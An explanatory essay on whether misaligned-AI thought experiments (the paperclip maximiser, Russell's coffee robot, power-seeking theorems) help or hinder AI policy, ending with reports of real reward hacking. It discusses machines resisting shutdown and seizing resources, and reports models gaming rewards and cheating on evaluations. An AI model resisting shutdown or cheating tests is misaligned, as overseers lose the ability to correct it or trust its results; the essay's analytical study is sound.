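# Whether thought experiments about misaligned AI help or hinder AI policy

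## What are these thought experiments meant to show?

Thought experiments about misaligned artificial intelligence are short imagined cases in which a very capable machine does enormous damage while pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its designers intended. In the best known, from 2003, a machine turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclips. For more than twenty years, researchers and campaigners have used such cases to explain why advanced AI might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Supporters think the cases make a difficult argument clear enough to act on. Critics think they distract governments from workable rules and from present harms such as discrimination, fraud, unsafe advice and lost jobs.

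A thought experiment is an imagined case, simplified on purpose, used to test or explain an argument. A scenario is a detailed imagined course of events, with dates, actors and decisions, written for planning or as a warning. Critics can fairly object that a scenario's events are unlikely, but it is a poor objection to the paperclip case that nobody would build such a machine. The case is meant to show how a few premises fit together, so a critic has to dispute the premises or the reasoning that connects them.

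### The paperclip maximiser

In the usual version of the story, engineers build a machine that is far better than people at planning and science, and whose goal, for one reason or another, is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine begins with ordinary manufacturing, then seeks more steel, more energy and better technology because they would yield more paperclips. It may redesign itself to become more intelligent for the same reason. People become frightened and try to switch it off or give it another goal. Either would mean fewer paperclips, so the machine stops them. It never malfunctions or comes to hate anyone, but it eventually takes the matter and energy that people need to live, along with the usable atoms in their bodies.

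The self-improvement step is optional. In *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon point out that a less brilliant AI might take over by some fairly narrow trick in a society that had already handed most of its work to machines. A runaway maximiser is an imagined, very capable agent that pursues one unlimited goal with every resource it can get. The paperclip machine is one because of its goal and its reach.

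Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gave the machine an exact definition. (Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.) The machine's score is the number of paperclips multiplied by the time each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip *i* lasts *tᵢ* seconds, the score is

*U* = *t₁* + *t₂* + … + *tₙ*

and the machine always takes the action from which it expects the highest *U*. Human beings are simply missing from the sum. The machine gains nothing by hurting them as such, and loses nothing either. It is convenient to say that it "wants" paperclips, but the word need not imply any feeling. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast conversation, Yudkowsky reduced the machine to a procedure that works out, over and over, which policy leads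 to the most paperclips and then carries that policy out.

Making paperclips is this machine's final goal, which it pursues as an end in itself. Its instrumental goals, such as steel, energy and its own survival, are only a means to that end. The story depends on two theses about final and instrumental goals.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Pairing a brilliant planner with a pointless aim illustrates the thesis, but many people find the pairing absurd. Yudkowsky defends it by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would work out how to make a great many, and they would keep growing food and doing research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that if a civilisation could be that good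 at making paperclips for pay, a machine could be just as good at making them for their own sake, with no defect in its reasoning.

This is a thesis about which minds are possible, and Yudkowsky grants that human values may well change as people become smarter. What it implies for AI depends on how strongly one reads it. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, gives a minimal version in which greater capability does not automatically bring good goals, so developers must work on both. The stronger version treats a machine's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave humanity alive. Only the stronger version implies that disaster is likely, and it needs evidence about how real machines acquire goals, which stories about paperclips cannot provide.

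The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival and resources. The middle of the story illustrates this. If the machine made teacups instead of paperclips, it would still gather energy, improve its technology and resist being switched off. It would also protect its goal, for a reason that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). An agent whose top goal is X judges every option by how far it serves X, including the option of becoming an agent that wants Y instead. It declines that change because an agent that wanted Y would do less for X. Bostrom saw good news in this as well as bad, because a machine that started out friendly would have the same reason to stay friendly.

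Asking for fewer paperclips does not obviously make the machine safer. In a version that AI Frontiers retells, the designers ask for exactly one million. The machine makes them but can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps checking until it has turned the solar system into counting equipment. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected score equals the probability of success. A machine that maximises only this score will therefore sacrifice anything the score leaves out to raise that probability from 99.9999 per cent to 99.99999.

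### Who told it first, and why

The earliest known mention of a paperclip machine is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Under the subject line "Re: who cares if humanity is doomed", he mentioned in passing a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer but had probably written it some months before, so the dates do not quite settle who had the idea first. Yudkowsky told Harris that as far as he knew the idea was his, but that it could still be Bostrom's. He believes he wrote an older and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, which nobody seems to have claimed.

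Yudkowsky says the paperclip story began as a reply to someone who asked what right people have to constrain beings smarter than themselves, since such beings would surely create something worthwhile. He used paperclips as an example of an outcome that stays worthless however broad-minded one tries to be about it. The story was therefore originally an argument against this kind of optimism about intelligence, and had little to do with factories or careless instructions.

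Bostrom offered the paperclip case as an illustration, not a forecast. He described the paper, the first academic paper to include the case, as a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", and he has since stressed that he does not think the paperclip story, as such, will necessarily happen. He used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought it might protect humanity from other dangers, such as wars fought with nanotechnology, so he concluded that the safest course was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

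### Wiener's factory, Minsky's mathematician and Russell's robot

The worry about machine purposes is much older than the paperclip thought experiment. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set it out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He started from existing programs that learned checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that humans may be able to correct such a machine in theory but not in practice, because it acts faster than its owners can understand what it is doing.

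Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He wanted profit but programmed the factory to make as many bottles as possible. This is a misspecified objective, a goal people give a machine that differs from what they want. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns military strategy from war games and is then given control of real weapons. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Engineers now call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. In his best-known sentence on the subject, Wiener warned that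 anyone who gives a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better check that its aim is "the purpose which we really desire".

Neither of Wiener's machines resists being stopped. The factory owner could stop production on any day of those six months, and the only reason he does not is that he does not know he should. In the later cases, the machines resist being stopped and seek resources.

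In one thought experiment, the goal is purely mathematical. Engineers ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (which a mathematician working with an AI proved in November 2026). The machine calculates that it has too little computing power, so it takes over the world's computers and then uses the rest of the planet's resources to build more. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, it converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. The designers do want a proof, the task has a natural end, and nothing in it refers to the physical world. All the harm comes from the instrumental goal of getting more computing power, so this example illustrates instrumental convergence more clearly than the paperclip one does.

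Writers usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but the evidence is thin. The Alignment Forum entry lists him only as "possibly" the source. A 2015 recollection by the engineer Eric Drexler, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, gives the attribution some support. Drexler recalled Minsky remarking, around 1990, that converting the resources of the universe into computers could be a subgoal of a machine. If his memory is right, the central idea was in circulation more than a decade before the paperclip thought experiment.

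In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, even if nobody has programmed it with a survival instinct. As Russell (2017) put it on a workshop slide, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If there is a 1% chance that somebody will press the switch before the coffee arrives, and nothing else can go wrong, disabling the switch raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 100%.

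The stories of the coffee robot and the paperclip machine address different doubts. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky described people who respect intelligence and cannot believe that anything so clever would devote itself to making paperclips. Others see a computer as a lifeless thing that does what it is told. They can easily believe that it would make paperclips, but not that it would ever become powerful. Harris offered the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson as an example of this second group, since Tyson had told him that he would just unplug the machine or take a shotgun to it. The coffee story responds to Tyson's doubt by showing that a capable enough machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, though it does not prove that the machine would succeed.

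Russell believes that design can solve the problem. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, but it should start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from people's choices. Such a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot is about to do something unwelcome. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, Russell imagines one standing beside Midas, the king in Greek legend who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The robot would have told him that he did not really want *everything* turned to gold, perhaps just a few objects that he could point at.

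### Two readings of the paperclip case

The bare story leaves open how the machine came by its goal, and people have filled the gap in two ways.

In the popular reading of the paperclip thought experiment, the mistake lies in the instruction, as it did with Midas and Wiener's factory owner, and the moral is to be careful what one asks for. Bostrom himself told the story this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI that runs a factory is given the final goal of maximising paperclip production. Researchers call this kind of mistake a failure of outer alignment.

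On the other reading, the designers intended a sensible goal, but the process that produced the machine left it with a different one, which could be anything, including making paperclips. This is a failure of inner alignment. The broader term, "misaligned objective", covers any goal a machine pursues that conflicts with its designers' intentions, whether or not the goal they gave it was at fault.

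Yudkowsky insists on the second reading. He told Harris that the factory version is a distortion, the kind scriptwriters produce because their plots need somebody to be stupid, and that the people at Google are not stupid enough to build a powerful AI and tell it to make paperclips. He fears that it is technically hard to give a machine any particular goal and have it keep that goal, so the goal it ends up with is in effect "randomly rolled". In 2022 he went further and called the lesson of the popular version "false and not valuable". According to Multicore and colleagues, paperclips were originally chosen because they carry less emotional load than curing cancer or winning a war. Some writers now prefer "squiggles", so that readers don't imagine a factory.

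The historical record is less clear than the complaint suggests. In the surviving message from March 2003, Yudkowsky did not explain where the machine's goal came from. That same year, Bostrom wrote about well-meaning programmers who make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", which fits either reading. The claim about the original lesson therefore rests mostly on what Yudkowsky said fifteen years later. This matters little for policy, because the second problem could be real regardless of who thought of it first.

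The right rules depend on which problem a legislator is trying to regulate. On the popular reading, the weak point is the written objective, so sensible rules would require companies to document the goals they set, have someone independent look for what those goals leave out, cap the resources a system may use, and pay for the damage when a badly chosen target causes harm. These rules resemble ordinary product regulation. On Yudkowsky's reading, they inspect the wrong thing, because even a flawless instruction is no guide to what the finished system will pursue. *The Flaw in the Paperclip Maximizer Thought Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point most bluntly, claiming that however precise the wording, people do not know how to ask for ten paperclips and get anything but a massacre. The post concedes that present models do nothing like this, and attributes that to their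 being too stupid. A legislator who believed its claim would want secure containment and tests of what trained systems do, including when they have an opportunity to misbehave. If no test could be trusted, they might want a limit on how capable a system anyone may build.

Russell's remedy deals with the misspecified objective by doing away with fixed objectives altogether. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a discussion of his later book, quotes him as wanting to move away from "machines that optimize a given objective". But designers who followed him would still have to make the machine care about human values, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make it care about anything in particular.

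Some dangers fall outside both readings. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also warned of creators who build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. Because the machine would have exactly the goal they intended, neither better instructions nor better training would prevent the harm. This is closer to misuse, in which people use an AI system as a tool to do harm.

### What would count as helping policy

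"Align AI with human values" is advice that a government cannot enforce as it stands. A policy is concrete when it names an actor, a duty, a trigger that brings the duty into force, and an enforcer who can act if the actor fails to comply. For example, a hypothetical rule could apply to frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). Before releasing a model that took more than a stated amount of computing to train, a developer must test whether the model interferes with attempts to shut it down. A regulator may block the release if the developer has not run the test. This rule is concrete largely because people can dispute every part of it, especially the computing threshold.

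Few of the proposals that came with the stories specify an actor, a duty, a trigger and an enforcer. Bostrom's recommendation that a superintelligence have friendliness as its top goal has a duty and an actor of sorts, the designers, but no trigger or enforcer. The same is true of Russell's design principles. The essay in AI Frontiers comes somewhat nearer. It argues that humans and AI systems may end up competing for scarce resources even if the systems are fairly human-like, and that the law should therefore let sufficiently capable systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits. Courts could enforce that, but "sufficiently capable" is not yet a trigger that a judge could apply. This is not a criticism of the authors, who were not drafting statutes. But somebody else has to do a good deal of work to turn the story into a rule, and the story may guide that work well or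 badly.

Legislation rarely mentions runaway maximisers. The nearest policy term is "loss of control", which means AI systems acting in ways that leave people unable to reliably direct, correct or stop them. The term covers both the coffee robot and the paperclip machine, regardless of how they got their goals.

Whether the thought experiments help or hinder policy involves five questions, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the argument is sound, which requires checking that its conclusions follow from its premises and observing the systems that companies have built. The second is whether talk of existential risk reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, so it isn't enough to show that space in the news is limited; those harms must get less attention or action than they otherwise would have. The third is whether the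 argument persuades people, which researchers can test by showing warnings to some people and not to others, then asking both groups which rules they support. The fourth is whether it shapes law, which can be studied through bills and statutes, the duties they create, and what their drafters had been reading and hearing. The fifth is whether it favours good remedies, since a rule inspired by the paperclip machine may still guard against the wrong danger or mainly suit the companies it is supposed to restrain.

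A thought experiment's effect on policy doesn't depend only on whether its argument is sound. A sound argument can fail to interest voters, and an unsound one can lead to a testing requirement that turns out to be worth having for other reasons.

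## Does the argument behind them go through?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning behind these stories in general terms in their papers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that a harmless goal does not make a machine harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. His favourite example was a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that a powerful enough one would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other people's computers and steal resources to serve its goal of playing chess. The reasoning about the off switch is the same as in Russell's coffee story, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later condensed it into one line.

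*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) made the case with the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Bostrom named five things that agents with very different final goals would find useful: survival, an unchanged final goal, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas people with many different aims fill in their tax returns without feeling an urge to do so.

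Neither author numbered his premises. With the addition of what the stories take for granted, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will build machines that choose actions by how well they serve a final goal, and that plan far better than people do.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee a good final goal.
3. At least one of these machines will have a final goal that leaves out something people need.
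4. For nearly any final goal, a machine is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps that goal, and gains capability and resources.
5. The machine will therefore pursue survival, capability and resources, even where this costs people their control or their lives.
6. It will be able to overcome human resistance.

Therefore, at least one machine will cause an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion follows if all six premises are true, but some premises support it much more than others. The second, orthogonality, supports it less than its fame suggests, because it is only a claim about which minds are possible and gives no reason to expect bad goals. Bostrom added that orthogonality does not establish how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

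The claim that survival and resources help with most goals is close to common sense, but Bostrom listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence. An agent with equally powerful rivals may find that expanding isn't worthwhile. The essay in AI Frontiers adds an exception from the work of its co-author Peter Salib. Like people building AI now, a machine could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals, so it might choose not to build one.

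Most of the serious disagreement is about the other premises, especially whether the machine's goal will be bad enough and whether it will seek power at people's expense. Whether it could win depends on its abilities and on how much people have already handed over to it, which reasoning about its goals can't settle.

### Can a brilliant machine keep a pointless goal?

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. The orthogonality thesis follows almost directly from that definition, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends an even narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals could physically exist.

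The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the narrow definition creates a problem elsewhere in the argument. A forum post about their paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, reduces the case for existential risk to two premises: that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine that can outthink people about everything can presumably outthink them about ethics too. But the machine that keeps pursuing paperclips seems to have only the kind of intelligence needed for planning.

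The usual reply is that a machine could reason very well about ethics without being moved by it. It might argue convincingly that making paperclips is pointless and still keep making them. Bostrom had anticipated something like the objection. He argued that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational mind, a machine might lack whatever faculty responds to them and still be an excellent planner. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well to get what he wants, for instance by scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

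The reply seems stronger in this exchange, but it defends only a possibility. For the argument to succeed, a machine that people actually build must have a very bad goal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even a machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to have goals so distorted that they gave almost no weight to keeping humans in control, or that some other goal far outweighed it.

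An example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book shows how such a distortion might look. Somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad doubts that a system with a good grasp of language and morality would take the request so literally. When he put the idea to a chatbot, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is decent evidence that the chatbot understood the request, but weaker evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real laboratories. AI Frontiers suggests that models which learn by imitating human text will tend to pick up roughly human goals, and that later training, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, may pull them away from those goals. Finding out how strong each effect is requires studying real systems.

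### Does a capable machine have to be a maximiser?

The first premise is easy to miss because the stories start with a machine that already pursues one goal relentlessly. Omohundro argued that we should expect such machines. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep driving in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by its own standards, and a rival could take money from it on every leg. A machine that can rewrite itself would want to remove weaknesses like this. A theorem in economics shows that an agent with none of them behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some score, which economists call utility.

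Bostrom was less sure that the pressure is strong. An agent that never meets anyone trying to exploit it, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having a few inconsistencies, and removing them takes effort. *Instrumental Divergence*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, raises the more basic doubt that software can play chess, direct air traffic and manage money without wanting anything, but then sets it aside. Even a perfectly consistent agent may value human welfare, since consistency puts no limit on what an agent values. So greater capability does not by itself turn a system into a runaway maximiser, but developers may build something close to one anyway, because a system that pursues goals persistently is useful.

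### Exactly one million paperclips

A modest target may not do much to limit a machine that does maximise, as the story of the endless recount suggests. In Bostrom's 2012 version, which appears in a footnote, the target is only 32 paperclips. The calculation here uses a million to make the source of the problem easier to see.

Suppose the machine scores 1 if exactly one million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. When it finishes the last one, it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to having miscounted, so its expected score is 0.999. If each recount, with a correction if needed, cuts the chance of error by 90%, the first recount adds 0.0009 to the expected score, the second adds 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and stopping adds nothing, so the machine keeps counting.

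Retellings tend to omit Bostrom's condition that the machine behaves this way only if it can use the extra resources without giving up anything else it values. If each recount used up something worth 0.00001 to the machine, it would make two and stop, because the third would be worth less than that. People stop counting for much the same reason, since they have other things to do.

The risk of being shut down can also deter the machine from seizing resources. If it has to make a million paperclips every year, it should not seize the local power grid to recount them a third time when there is even a one-in-100,000 chance that angry neighbours will close the factory and make it miss next year's target. This risk would not deter a machine that was certain nobody could stop it.

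Deadlines also help. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, and points out that hoarding resources or redesigning itself would just delay the milk. That holds only until the milk arrives, after which the machine might start checking whether it had really delivered it. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the machine does after the tenth minute can affect whether it succeeded. The million-paperclip case is therefore good evidence that a small quantity is not a safety limit, but poor evidence that no limit would work.

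### Why would a clever machine want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun are among those who suspect that fear of power-seeking machines comes from treating machines like people. Evolution gave humans their ambition and their fear of death. On this view, intelligence is an ability to solve problems, and there is no reason why a highly intelligent machine should also want to dominate anyone.

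This objection is right about machines that love power for its own sake, and Bostrom would agree with it. It is close to the orthogonality thesis, since it separates intelligence from desire. But the chess robot could seek power without loving it, because it needs to be on and to have a computer in order to play chess.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter with mathematics. Their central idea is visible in a small example. Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, after which it can choose any of *n* other outcomes. Nobody knows what the machine values, so let the value of each outcome be a separate random draw from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, which gives

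probability that staying on is best = *n* / (*n* + 1)

The calculation does not involve fear or ambition. The figure is 75% when a machine that stays on has three outcomes available to it, and 99% when it has 99.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A situation gives a machine more power if, averaged over the goals it might have, it can do better from there. Written out, the power of a situation *s* is

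Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the machine can collect in total starting from *s*, and E is the average over possible goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience, with a reward one step later worth γ times as much. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the machine's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A machine that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

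The theorem does not need independent draws. It applies to any set of values and covers every way of assigning them to the outcomes. If three outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0, there are six possible assignments, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two. In general, whenever an assignment makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's value with that of some other outcome produces an assignment in which staying on is best. Shutdown therefore can't be best in more than half of the assignments. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can end the game. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but the scoring changes, the best long-run strategy under most scoring rules still avoids being eaten straight away.

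The result depends on the strong assumptions that the machine behaves optimally and that its world has finitely many states, which it can observe fully. Trained systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated, but developers try to bring them closer to optimal, and Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over.

The result on shutdown also assumes that the machine optimizes its average reward over the long run. A machine that looks only one step ahead compares the single state that follows shutdown with the single state that follows staying on, so the odds of it favoring either are even, however many possibilities lie further along. Some of the paper's other results hold however far ahead the machine looks, but they require the environment to have an exact symmetry that is hard to find in practice.

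The assumption about goals matters most for policy. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean most ways of shuffling the values, with each shuffle counted equally. Developers, however, try to specify good goals rather than choosing them by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that it may be hard to find a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They also say they do not yet understand when a machine that seeks power in their sense would take power away from anyone else. They conjecture, but did not prove, that it would gather resources at others' expense.

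### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's main complaint is about this last gap. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power is useful to a machine does not show that the machine will pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

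Thorstad thinks the theorem doesn't close the gap either. A machine with more power in Turner's sense is better placed to achieve its goals, and it would seek such power even if its goal were to save the whales. Resistance to shutdown matters a great deal once a machine is doing something terrible, because people couldn't just stop it, but it doesn't explain why the machine would start.

He also argues against the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless internal states in which the machine does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. In the small example, with *n* outcomes outside Dreamland and *m* inside, staying out is best with probability *n* / (*n* + *m*). With 99 outcomes outside and 9,900 inside, that is about 1%. Either most machines would choose Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to avoid, or a clever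 machine would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them alike. The second answer is surely right, but accepting it means admitting that counting outcomes is a bad guide to what a machine will do.

This seriously weakens the theorem as a prediction, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, because there is no chess in Dreamland. He reasons from the content of the goal, and a machine has to be running to do most jobs that people want done. It is therefore easier to argue that a machine would resist shutdown if its goals are ordinary than if they are random. But Thorstad seems right that neither the informal argument nor the theorem shows that this resistance would lead machines to disempower humanity.

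Gallow reaches a related conclusion by taking the idea of random goals literally. He says that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him. So he asks which actions a perfectly rational machine would choose if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that, for a single choice between two actions, the machine is equally likely to prefer either.

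That is consistent with the figure of *n* / (*n* + 1), because the cases differ in what happens afterwards. If staying on leads to one of 99 outcomes by chance, a machine with random desires is as likely to prefer shutdown as not. The probability that it prefers to stay on is 99% only if it can later choose among the 99 outcomes. Gallow finds that a machine with random desires is more likely to choose actions that leave more choices open, actions that leave less to chance and actions that preserve its desires. He finds no similar tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. The tendencies he finds can be slight. In one illustration, the machine chooses its three available actions about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. Keeping options open also need not mean conquest, because a machine may have fewer options in a world where people are not in charge of anything.

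A good reply to part of this argument is that real goals have more structure than Gallow assumes. He assumes that we can't infer anything about how much a machine values one possible world from how much it values another. But a machine that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one, and extra steel and energy are systematically useful for goals of that sort. His result therefore counts against the argument that catastrophe is the default because a machine's goals will be random. Someone who argues from the goals that developers are likely to produce can accept his result, but has to say which goals those are.

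Philosophers have also challenged details of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is no longer failing to pursue anything it wants. That may be right about rationality, but a machine that ranks its options by expected paperclips would still give a lower rank to ceasing to care about paperclips. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version also needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If it means raising the chance of success, the account needs a baseline for comparison. A machine that can already fetch the milk, for example, improves its chances very little by owning the dairy.

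### A machine that is unsure of its objective

The argument has been useful to people who design machines, whatever its defects as a forecast. Russell answered the reasoning about the off switch by proposing that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, which changes its calculation of whether to let itself be switched off.

Suppose a machine is considering an action. It thinks there is a 70% chance that people would welcome the action, which would be worth +10, and a 30% chance that they would hate it, which would be worth −15. If it simply goes ahead, the expected value is

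0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5

If it proposes the action first and leaves an informed human free to veto it, the human allows the good version and blocks the bad one:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The machine's payoff is 4.5 higher if it leaves the human in charge, so it has an incentive to keep the off switch working. A machine with a fixed objective has no such incentive, because its objective already determines the value of its next action and a veto can't raise its payoff.

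How much this helps depends on how well informed the human is. If the human makes the wrong call one time in ten, in either direction, deferring is worth 5.85, still far better than the 2.5 from going ahead without asking. The human would have to be wrong about 39% of the time before the machine did better by ignoring them. But if the machine is 99% sure that people would welcome the action, going ahead is worth 9.75 and deferring to the same human is worth only about 8.9, so the machine has reason to overrule people. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, but if it has misunderstood what people value, it loses its reason to defer exactly when people need it to. Russell's idea therefore replaces the problem of writing down the right goal with the problem of making sure a machine stays uncertain when it should, which may be easier but is not trivial.

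Others have focused on the fact that the machine in the paperclip story pays nothing for the harm it does. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, see many of these cases as versions of pollution or overfishing, where one party gains and others bear the damage. They propose to make AI agents pay for the harm they do. Under one pricing rule they build on, a machine that takes a field must pay what everyone else loses by it. If that loss is 20, the machine leaves the field alone when the field is worth 8 to it, but takes it and pays the 20 when it is worth 30. An agent that wanted enough fields and had a large enough budget could still buy a great many, and the scheme only works if somebody can make a very capable machine pay. For systems that people can still control, however, it is a familiar kind of regulation.

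### What a policymaker may infer

Policymakers can conclude from the argument alone that a harmless purpose is weak evidence of a harmless system. Even if a developer describes the purpose honestly, the chess robot would still have a reason to interfere with its off switch. So if a system can plan around its off switch, regulators should not count the switch as a safeguard until someone has tested whether the system interferes with it.

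The argument's conditions also help identify which systems deserve the most scrutiny. The worry is greatest for a machine that plans far ahead towards an open-ended target, faces no penalty for using resources and is unlikely to be stopped by human resistance. It is much smaller for one that has ten minutes and a fixed budget. A government could reasonably ask more of a company whose system runs for weeks with access to money and computing power than of one whose system answers a question and stops, without taking a view on human extinction.

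The argument doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. The 99% in the small example is a proportion of imaginary goals, so a minister would be wrong to quote it as the chance that a real system will resist shutdown. The premises are also not enough to choose between a testing requirement and a ban on more capable systems. That choice depends on which goals training produces and how reliably tests can detect the bad ones.

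## Do actual AI systems behave as the thought experiments predict?

Companies have built systems that can plan, write software and work for days without help, so arguments about machine behaviour no longer have to rely only on imagined cases. Most of these systems are large language models. Companies first train them to predict human writing, which teaches them to imitate people, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. There is plenty of evidence that these systems exploit badly specified objectives, but little that they misunderstand requests the way a fairy-tale genie does. The evidence on whether they try to preserve themselves or acquire resources is newer and harder to interpret.

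### Points instead of results

Specification gaming was familiar long before language models. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing video game. The agent was rewarded for points, and it collected them by driving in circles instead of racing. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner retells the case as one of the oldest lessons of reinforcement learning, that a model maximises the reward it gets, whatever its designers wanted. The failure was a small-scale version of Wiener's bottle factory, and it did no harm because the boat could not affect anything outside the game.

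According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded it for using calculators. The case fits Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story better than the popular one, because the fault came from training and a more carefully worded request would not have fixed it.

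By 2026, cheating was common enough to interfere with measurement. METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, tried to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that the model attempted to cheat so often that METR could not be confident of its real abilities. This is a problem for any rule that relies on tests, because a model that cheats on ability tests may also cheat on safety tests.

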